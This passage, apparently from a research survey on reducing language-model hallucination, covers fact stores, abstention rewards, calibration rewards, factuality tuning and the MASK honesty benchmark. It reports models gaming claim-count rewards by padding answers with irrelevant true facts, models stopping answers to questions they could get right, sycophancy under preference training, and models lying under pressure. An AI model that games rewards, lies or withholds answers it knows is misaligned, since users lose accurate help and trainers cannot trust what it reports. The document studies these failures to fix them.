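The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Most tokens in an answer carry no risk of error, because they only complete the grammar or repeat earlier text, and a model can correct itself a sentence later. With browsing, GPT-5-thinking made errors in only 1% of its claims on FActScore, which would be surprising if long answers inevitably became less accurate as they went on.

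LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as an alternative. A JEPA predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of its input rather than every missing word or pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details. He hopes that such systems will learn how the world works and plan their actions, whereas a language model only continues a text.

Researchers have barely tested whether this approach improves factual accuracy. The best-known JEPA models learn from images and video, and researchers have tested them on tasks such as recognising objects and actions. Those results don't measure how often such a system would get a birthday wrong. A JEPA also keeps what it learns in its weights, so on its own it wouldn't make a false fact any easier to find or replace. LeCun may be right about the route to human-level intelligence, but there is much better evidence that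 lookups reduce false answers.

### What can go wrong with a store

LMLM and Co-LMLM both build their stores automatically from the training text, so the stores can inherit its errors. If web pages repeat the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the store may well contain it too. The design can move facts out of the weights for any corpus, but it doesn't check whether they are true.

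A developer can at least find a bad entry and see where it came from, but there may be many such entries to delete. Co-LMLM's largest store has 2.2 billion entries, one for each marked fact in the corpus, so a myth that appears on a thousand pages could leave a thousand entries. LMLM's database has a similar problem with relation names. Its 54.6 million facts use 8.5 million different relations, which suggests that many facts of the same kind are stored under slightly different labels.

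The annotation also introduces some mistakes. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles, and they looked over several of the articles by hand. About 89% of the annotations marked a real fact that hadn't already been marked, and 76% were right in every respect. The annotator missed 19 of 723 facts. It can't invent a stored value, because Co-LMLM copies each value from the source, but a badly chosen phrase can still teach the model to look things up in the wrong places.

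Some knowledge also won't fit in a short entry. Zhao and colleagues accept that ordinary retrieval is better for long or unstructured material and for questions that take several steps. Co-LMLM's free text helps, but each entry is still a short phrase. Many of the HalluHard errors in the previous section were claims that went beyond what a source supported, and a store of phrases doesn't obviously help a model to interpret a source such as a court ruling.

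It also isn't clear how far reasoning can be separated from knowledge. Supporters hope that moving facts out of the weights will leave more room for reasoning. But a doctor uses remembered facts to notice that a dose looks wrong, and a model that has to look up every figure might not notice. The common-sense tests show only that small models lose little, and they aren't hard enough to settle the question.

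The most serious gap in the evidence is that the models that learned to use lookups from scratch have fewer than 400 million parameters. Larger models memorise more, so lookups might add less. The tests also mostly cover the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. Post-training could disrupt lookups too, because Co-LMLM searches with its own activations. Fine-tuning changes those activations, so they may no longer match the stored vectors. Every commercial model goes through post-training, and Feldman and colleagues leave this problem open.

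Finally, lookups can fail. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to PopQA and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the model looked up the right kind of thing but got back the wrong text. In 12, it didn't look up the answer at all, or looked up something else. It misused the right text only once, so its main weakness is finding facts. Some of these errors were partly due to ambiguous questions. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the system returned Bob Woodward, who did write a book of that name, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman.

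Forcing the model to search before every answer raised its score on SimpleQA Verified from 21.7% to 27.6%. On PopQA, the same rule corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

The system's behavior when the store has no answer matters even more for truthfulness. Zhao and colleagues argue that a system can detect a failed lookup, whereas an ordinary model just guesses. In their biography tests, a query with no close match returned the word "unknown", but they hadn't trained the model on what to write after it. Co-LMLM instead answers from its weights when nothing in the store is similar enough, which brings back the guessing that the store was supposed to prevent. A failed lookup is a useful warning, but the model still has to learn to abstain when it gets one.

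## Rewarding a model for knowing when not to answer

A language model can make up a person's birthday even when the database it queried returns "unknown", partly depending on what its training rewarded. The simplest argument for a new training objective is that models guess because guessing scores better than abstaining, so changing the scoring should teach them to stop guessing. This would change how a model responds to questions it can't answer, without adding any facts to the model.

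### When a guess pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for an error. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. The last three columns of the table give the expected score from answering.

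| Penalty *L* | Threshold | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy, under which a model should guess a birthday even with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A grader can also set these thresholds without negative marks by giving errors 0 and abstentions *L*/(1 + *L*). If abstaining earns 0.75, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

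In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its graders use a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. Although o4-mini was more accurate, it made more than three times as many errors. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and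 got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from abstaining.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues use the term *open rubric* for a question that states its own scoring rule. They wanted to know whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system outputs the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

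In February 2026, they tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models. Each cell in the table below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
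| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy and raised every score under a stated penalty of 1. A developer who wanted to top a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would therefore leave it out.

The second column of scores complicates this a little, because the check already helps when errors lose a point, even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty raises most models' scores without the check, because they can then adjust how often they guess. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The small gains in the "no penalty, stated" column come from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers, since abstaining is pointless there.

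Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough.

They point out several limits. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so ordinary benchmarks are closer to real use. A benchmark with unstated penalties that fit each context could also test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. For example, a wrong acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining don't account for a hedged answer that begins "I would guess". They also used each model's default settings without equalising costs, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the models.

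### From a score to a training reward

A benchmark influences which model a developer chooses, but a reward changes the model directly. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, turned the penalty of 1 into a reward for reinforcement learning: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They used a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

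advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives four answers to the question "When was Napoleon born?"

| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1769" | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| "1768" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
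| "1771" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so abstaining gets the same negative advantage as an error. With the three-valued reward, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so abstaining gets a positive advantage. If the group had two right answers and one wrong one, the mean would be 0.25 and abstaining would get an advantage of −0.30. Abstaining is therefore rewarded only when the model is wrong more often than right, which is the same 50% threshold as before.

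Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning uses the right-or-wrong reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that models trained this way stop refusing questions that have no answer. It attributes this to rewards that don't discourage overconfident answers, and suggests that refusals may also be too rare in the training data. It proposes adding artificial, unsolvable maths problems to the training data, so that refusing is sometimes correct.

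The TruthRL results show the tax clearly. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, the question-answering benchmark that Wei and colleagues trained on.

| Training | Documents supplied? | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Three-valued reward | No | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| None | Yes | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
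| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-valued reward | Yes | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward raised correct answers by less than 3 points and errors by almost 13, because the model guessed where it used to abstain. The three-valued reward removed more than half of the errors and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. With documents, the model trained on the three-valued reward was more accurate and made fewer errors than the untrained model, though the right-or-wrong reward gave the highest accuracy.

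Wei and colleagues also found that, on hard questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with a right-or-wrong reward gave false answers to nearly all of them. Questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, are a good test because they make guessing easy. On these questions, the three-valued reward cut the error rate from 39.8% to 16.5%.

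### How much should abstaining earn?

If errors cost 1 point and abstaining earns *r*, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues compared three values of *r* while supplying the model with documents. At −0.5, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions and was wrong on 26.9%. At 0, it abstained on 24.0% and was wrong on 19.4%, and at 0.5, it abstained on 33.7% and was wrong on 15.8%.

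They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The best reward depends on how much the model's users value an abstention.

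*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider comparison on two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B. The models answered four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The model columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
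|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining is never the better choice. At the other end, a reward of 0.3 made Granite abstain on every question, while Qwen still answered most of them. Qwen's error rate fell to 10.3%, from 32.5% for the original model without an "I don't know" option. Its accuracy also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

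Reinforcement learning also can't reward an abstention that the model never tries. On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning and 0.0% after. Jha and colleagues got round this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 26% of the problems wrong instead of 54%, but it solved 35% instead of 46%.

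### Matching the reward to what the model can answer

A fixed reward for abstaining doesn't account for how well the model could do on a particular question with more training. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that this makes models too cautious. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only errors and abstentions, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in these groups. The model then learns to abstain before it learns to answer questions it could have got right. In one of their runs with the three-valued reward and 64 questions per training step, the model soon abstained on everything. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

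KARL makes two changes. First, the reward depends on whether the group contains a correct answer. If it does, correct answers earn 1, and errors and abstentions earn −1. If it doesn't, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the Napoleon example, one of the four answers was right, so abstaining would get −0.58, as it does with the right-or-wrong reward.

Second, training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the right-or-wrong reward. This reward ignores groups that contain only errors and abstentions, so the model can practise answering. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question to turn the remaining errors into abstentions. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

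These are their percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

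KARL is the only method here that reduced errors and raised accuracy on both models. It also does best on the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use, which combines all three percentages. It does less well on a score that simply penalises errors. With a penalty of 1, KARL beats the three-valued reward on Llama (0.26 to 0.23) but loses on Qwen (0.02 to 0.07). With a penalty of 3, it loses on both. KARL suits a developer who wants more answers, but not one for whom errors are very harmful.

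KARL's test of what a model can answer probably contributes to these errors. It counts a question as answerable if one answer in the group is correct, even though that answer may be a lucky guess. If a model is right 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of including a correct one. When it does, KARL punishes abstaining as much as being wrong. But by the threshold for a penalty of 1, the model should abstain unless it is right more than half the time.

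Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the whole group instead of a single success. They start with the three-valued reward, calculate the advantages as usual, then add

λ(1 − 2*p*)

to the advantage of each abstention, where *p* is the share of attempted answers that were right and λ (lambda), the strength of the adjustment, is normally 1. In the example about Napoleon, one attempt in three was right, so the adjustment is 0.33 and the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.30 to about 0.63. If two attempts in three had been right, it would fall from −0.30 to about −0.63.

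They make the adjustment after calculating the advantages because a higher reward for abstaining would raise the group mean. That would lower the advantage of a correct answer on hard questions, where correct answers are rare. When they changed the reward directly, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

The gains from TIAR are hard to distinguish from chance. Pan and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, 31 sets of questions, many of which a model should decline to answer. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which is high only if the model abstains on most of the questions it should and few of the others. TIAR beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of the 31 sets, about what one would expect if the two methods were equally good. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that TIAR scored best in five of six categories, but in their main comparison it came first or joint first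 in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen. Each result also comes from a single training run. A strength of 0.3 did worse than 0 or 0.5, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

### Models that abstain on everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can stop answering entirely even when the penalty is exactly what the developer wants. A badly chosen reward may therefore not fully explain why Granite answered nothing at a reward of 0.3.

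Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its training questions and 5% of the time on the other half. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. The model averages −1.1 if it answers everything and 0 if it always abstains. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which averages 0.3. But training adjusts a model gradually, and the same internal signals help determine whether it answers many different questions. Large penalties on the hard questions can therefore make it less likely to answer the easy ones too.

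One might expect the easy questions to pull the model back. But every adjustment to the probability of answering, *a*, is proportional to

*a*(1 − *a*)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. A model that almost never answers gets almost no evidence that it would have been right. Developers usually add a second term, called a KL penalty, to keep the model close to its starting point. Che and colleagues show that this term's pull on the model contains the same factor, so it shrinks along with the reward signal. The average reward still climbs from −1.1 towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

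GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If a group contains seven abstentions and one error, the error's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. A correct answer in its place would get +2.65, so a developer who chose a penalty of 9 to set a 90% threshold would get a 50% threshold once the model rarely answers.

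Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 models with a mixture of questions designed so that answering everything loses points. They set aside 500 questions that the model could answer well and measured how likely it was to answer them as training progressed. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, so the losses on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

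In the single run Che and colleagues tried with a 7-billion-parameter model, it collapsed just as fast but started answering again after more than 6,000 steps. In both cases the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They haven't tested refusals written in free text.

In their theory, a model can collapse only if its average chance of being right is below the threshold, which fits the results of Jha and colleagues surprisingly well. Granite originally got 46.8% of the medical questions right, and it abstained on 78% of them at a threshold of 50% and on all of them at 65%. Qwen originally got 67.5% right, above both thresholds, and it kept answering. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned one version of Granite to abstain on questions it got wrong, and that version still answered most of the medical questions at a threshold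 of 50%.

TruthRL and TIAR reduced hallucination without collapsing. Che and colleagues point out that both use a penalty of 1, so GRPO has no larger penalty to cancel. Carefully chosen training questions or supplied documents may also have made answering worthwhile on average. Llama met that condition on CRAG with documents because it started with more correct answers than wrong ones.

### Rewarding stated confidence

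Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and gives a probability that its answer is right. After training, the system withholds any answer whose probability is below a set threshold. A hospital could set the threshold at 90% and a quiz app at 50%, using the same model.

This works only if training rewards accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models this way with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

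reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, which people have long used to grade forecasts. With a stated confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. With a confidence of 0.2, they earn 0.36 and −0.04.

If the answer's real chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

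The second term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. The model therefore gains nothing from choosing a worse answer to make its confidence easier to get right.

The logarithmic score lacks this property. It also favours accurate confidence, but its penalty for confident errors has no limit. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with an honest confidence of 0.3, the logarithmic version of the reward averages −0.31. The model would do better to deliberately give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of 0.

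Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
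| Right-or-wrong reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. RLCR almost eliminated it and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On maths problems, the error was 0.26 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.10 after RLCR.

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. RLCR's 0.69 is an improvement, but many errors still have higher confidence than correct answers, so a threshold would let some errors through and withhold some correct answers. Yona and colleagues stress this difference between calibration and discrimination.

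Kalai and colleagues warn against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that always gave false answers with a stated confidence of 0% would have no calibration error. RLCR's reward for correct answers is meant to prevent models from learning to do this, though Che and colleagues think that reward should carry more weight. When correctness and calibration are weighted equally, a model that honestly states its probability *p* of being correct earns an average reward of *p*². This is almost flat near *p* = 0, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains little reward from small improvements. Doubling the reward for correctness raises the average to *p* + *p*², which increases faster near *p* = 0.

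Che and colleagues tested the doubled version on the same mixture of questions that had made their other models stop answering. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of the questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 98%, with 94% accuracy. But they read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe instead of asking the model to state it. They haven't shown that the repair works with stated confidence, and they cite evidence that stated confidence depends more on how committed a model is to an answer than on whether the answer is correct.

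A confidence reward may also help with errors that the other rewards can't correct. If a model answers 1768 every time it samples a year for Napoleon's birth, all its answers get −1 under the three-valued reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With RLCR, a wrong answer at 60% confidence gets a higher reward than the same answer at 90%, so training can still lower the model's confidence in 1768, though it can't teach the model the correct year, 1769, if the model never samples it.

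These methods all need a known correct answer for every training question, and they grade one short answer at a time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that three outcomes are too coarse for longer text. A biography can contain twenty true claims and two false ones, and none of these rewards would show which two to remove.

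## Rewarding accurate claims and honest reports

Someone has to find the two false claims in a biography with twenty true ones before a trainer can penalise them. Ordinary preference training doesn't require this check, because raters only pick the answer they like better, which Mitchell warned is much easier than judging accuracy. Researchers who share his worry want the reward to measure truth or honesty directly. Some reward a model for each accurate claim, while others reward it for honestly reporting what it represents or what it has done.

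### What raters reward

Raters rarely have time to check a long answer. The two people who checked HalluHard answers by hand needed about an hour per answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) cites earlier work in which models became overly agreeable when training relied too heavily on people's preferences.

Results in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) suggest that a judge can prefer one model's answers to another's even when they are less accurate overall. The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that answer directly. They used six sets of questions that call for long answers. Web searches supported 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and R1 also made fewer correct claims per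 answer. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answer was more helpful, it preferred R1's 55% of the time. For the other reasoning model, QwQ 32B, 38.3% of claims were supported, compared with 51.4% for its counterpart, and GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time.

This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o only stands in for human raters and may have rated the answers highly for good reasons, such as clearer organisation. Still, a reward based on its judgements would have favoured the less accurate model both times.

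### From claims to preferences

Factuality tuning trains a model using a count of accurate claims instead of raters' preferences. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced an early version in 2023. Chen and colleagues describe it as training on questions from the same domain it was meant to improve. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the model.
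2. Have a language model split each answer into claims short enough to check separately, such as "Napoleon was born in Corsica".
3. Check each claim against a source, such as Wikipedia or search results. Without a source, turn the claim into a question, put it to the model several times, and score the claim by how often the model gives the same answer.
4. Pair two of the answers and label the one with the higher share of supported claims as preferred.
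5. Train the model to favour the preferred answers.

For the last step, developers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

loss = −ln sigmoid(β[ln *r*(preferred) − ln *r*(rejected)])

where *r* is the probability that the model now gives an answer divided by the probability it gave before training, and β (beta) controls how far the model may move. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1.

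Of the two ways of checking, only checking against a source catches confident errors. If the model gives the same wrong date every time, the consistency check misses it, as semantic entropy does. But even with a source, if no sampled answer has the right date, the best available answer is one that omits it, so the model learns to leave the date out rather than correct it.

Chen and colleagues tried DPO on Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning. They sampled ten answers to each question and, among pairs of similar length, chose the pair with the largest difference in accuracy. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without the length restriction the model might have learned just to write less. The share of supported claims (precision) rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 37.8% of the time. This may be partly because GPT-4o favors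 fluent answers even when they are false. DPO also compares whole answers, so it rewards any false claims in the preferred one. A later method, Mask-DPO, is designed to address this.

### Gaming a claim count

Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which scores new answers as the model produces them. This gives the model more chances to find loopholes. One is to say less, since a single true claim is easier to produce than fifty true ones and has the same perfect precision. Another is to add true claims that don't answer the question. When the researchers asked one of their early models who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

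Their reward has a term for each problem:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

- *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total, so the first term is close to precision.
- The second term rewards detail. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before.
- *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original model itself.

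Suppose a model can answer a question about Napoleon in three ways. A full answer makes 20 claims, 17 of them true. A short answer makes 5 claims, all true. A padded answer makes 40 claims, 36 of them true, but most are about the history of France. The judge prefers only the full answer to the original model's answer.

| Reward | Full answer | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision term only | 0.81 | 0.83 | **0.88** |
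| Plus relevance (μ = 0.1) | **0.91** | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Plus relevance and a little detail (λ = 0.01) | **0.94** | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Plus relevance and more detail (λ = 0.1) | 1.20 | 1.01 | **1.24** |

With the relevance term, the full answer scores highest, but a large reward for detail makes the padded answer score highest again. Something similar happened in training. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions, and GPT-4o measured the win rate against the original model.

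| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
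| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The third row looks best on claim counts, but Chen and colleagues read the answers and found them full of general statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding precision alone surprisingly raised the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0. The +1 in the first term may have helped, since one true claim on its own earns only 0.5, while fifty earn 0.98.

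The relevance term brings back the kind of judgement that the method was supposed to replace, though its weight is small and the claim counts still measure truth. The lack of manual checks, which would cost about $4 per answer, is a more serious concern. The training and test checkers use different models but follow the same procedure, so the model may have learned some of the procedure's quirks. Precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, but more than half of the claims still lacked support.

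### Rewarding the reasoning, and changing the examples

An answer can also go wrong while the model is reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes splitting the reasoning into sentences and having a language model check whether the evidence supports each one. The reward combines these checks with a score for the final answer, so training provides more feedback than a single right-or-wrong judgment.

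In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied short questions with known answers. On TriviaQA, reasoning corrected 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers but turned another 7.5% from right to wrong. In one example, the model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island, but after reasoning it answered the United Kingdom.

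The MARGO method samples six answers with reasoning and two without, and compares all eight as one group. Suppose the two direct answers are right and receive a reward of 1, while the six reasoned ones are wrong and receive −1. Their advantages are then 1.73 and −0.58, so training discourages the reasoning that led to the wrong answers. If all eight answers had used reasoning and been wrong, every advantage would have been zero.

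Across six sets of questions, MARGO raised average accuracy from 22.8% to 25.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 23.3% and 27.9%. The researchers chose training questions on which reasoning made a clear difference. When they used random questions instead, Qwen3-4B barely improved.

False claims can also enter through the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, which teach a model to imitate every claim they contain. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, change the training loss instead of adding a reward. They give each sentence in an example answer a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1, and a sentence that depends on a riskier one inherits its score. They then add a penalty for the tokens that state facts:

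penalty = −risk × ln(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the token in the example. If a date has a risk of 0.5 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.46. The ordinary loss still pushes the probability up, and the penalty, which has a weight of 0.1, slightly weakens that push. PRISM applies the penalty only if the token is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was cut in proportion to its risk. Oddly, a claim with the maximum risk of 1 never receives the penalty, because the cut would reduce its probability to zero.

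PRISM's gains over ordinary fine-tuning were modest. The average factual score rose from 74.0 to 74.5 on Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 on Qwen3-8B, and from 71.5 to 72.9 on Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the penalty weight to 0.5 on Qwen3-4B lowered its average score on general tasks from 77.1 to 73.3. The factual tests used short questions with relevant passages supplied, plus an automatic hallucination detector, so they are weak evidence of how PRISM would affect a long biography written from memory.

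### Separating a lie from a mistake

All of these methods compare what a model writes with the truth or the available evidence. Honesty training instead compares it with what the model represents as true. To measure honesty, the MASK benchmark first establishes the model's belief by asking neutral questions.

One of its propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The table shows how MASK would classify some possible answers.

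| Three neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | 5% | A lie |
| 13%, 13%, 13% | 13% | An honest mistake |
| 13%, 13%, 13% | 11.4% | A lie that happens to be true |
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | Avoids giving a figure | Evasion, not a lie |
| 9%, 11.4%, 13% | 5% | No belief, so not a lie |

The full MASK benchmark has about 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure they use, which include asking a model to defend a falsehood it has already told, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or invent statistics. When Ren and colleagues published the benchmark in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, though both models are now old. To check that MASK was identifying real lies, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether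 its earlier answer had been true. Its replies agreed with MASK's classification 83.6% of the time.

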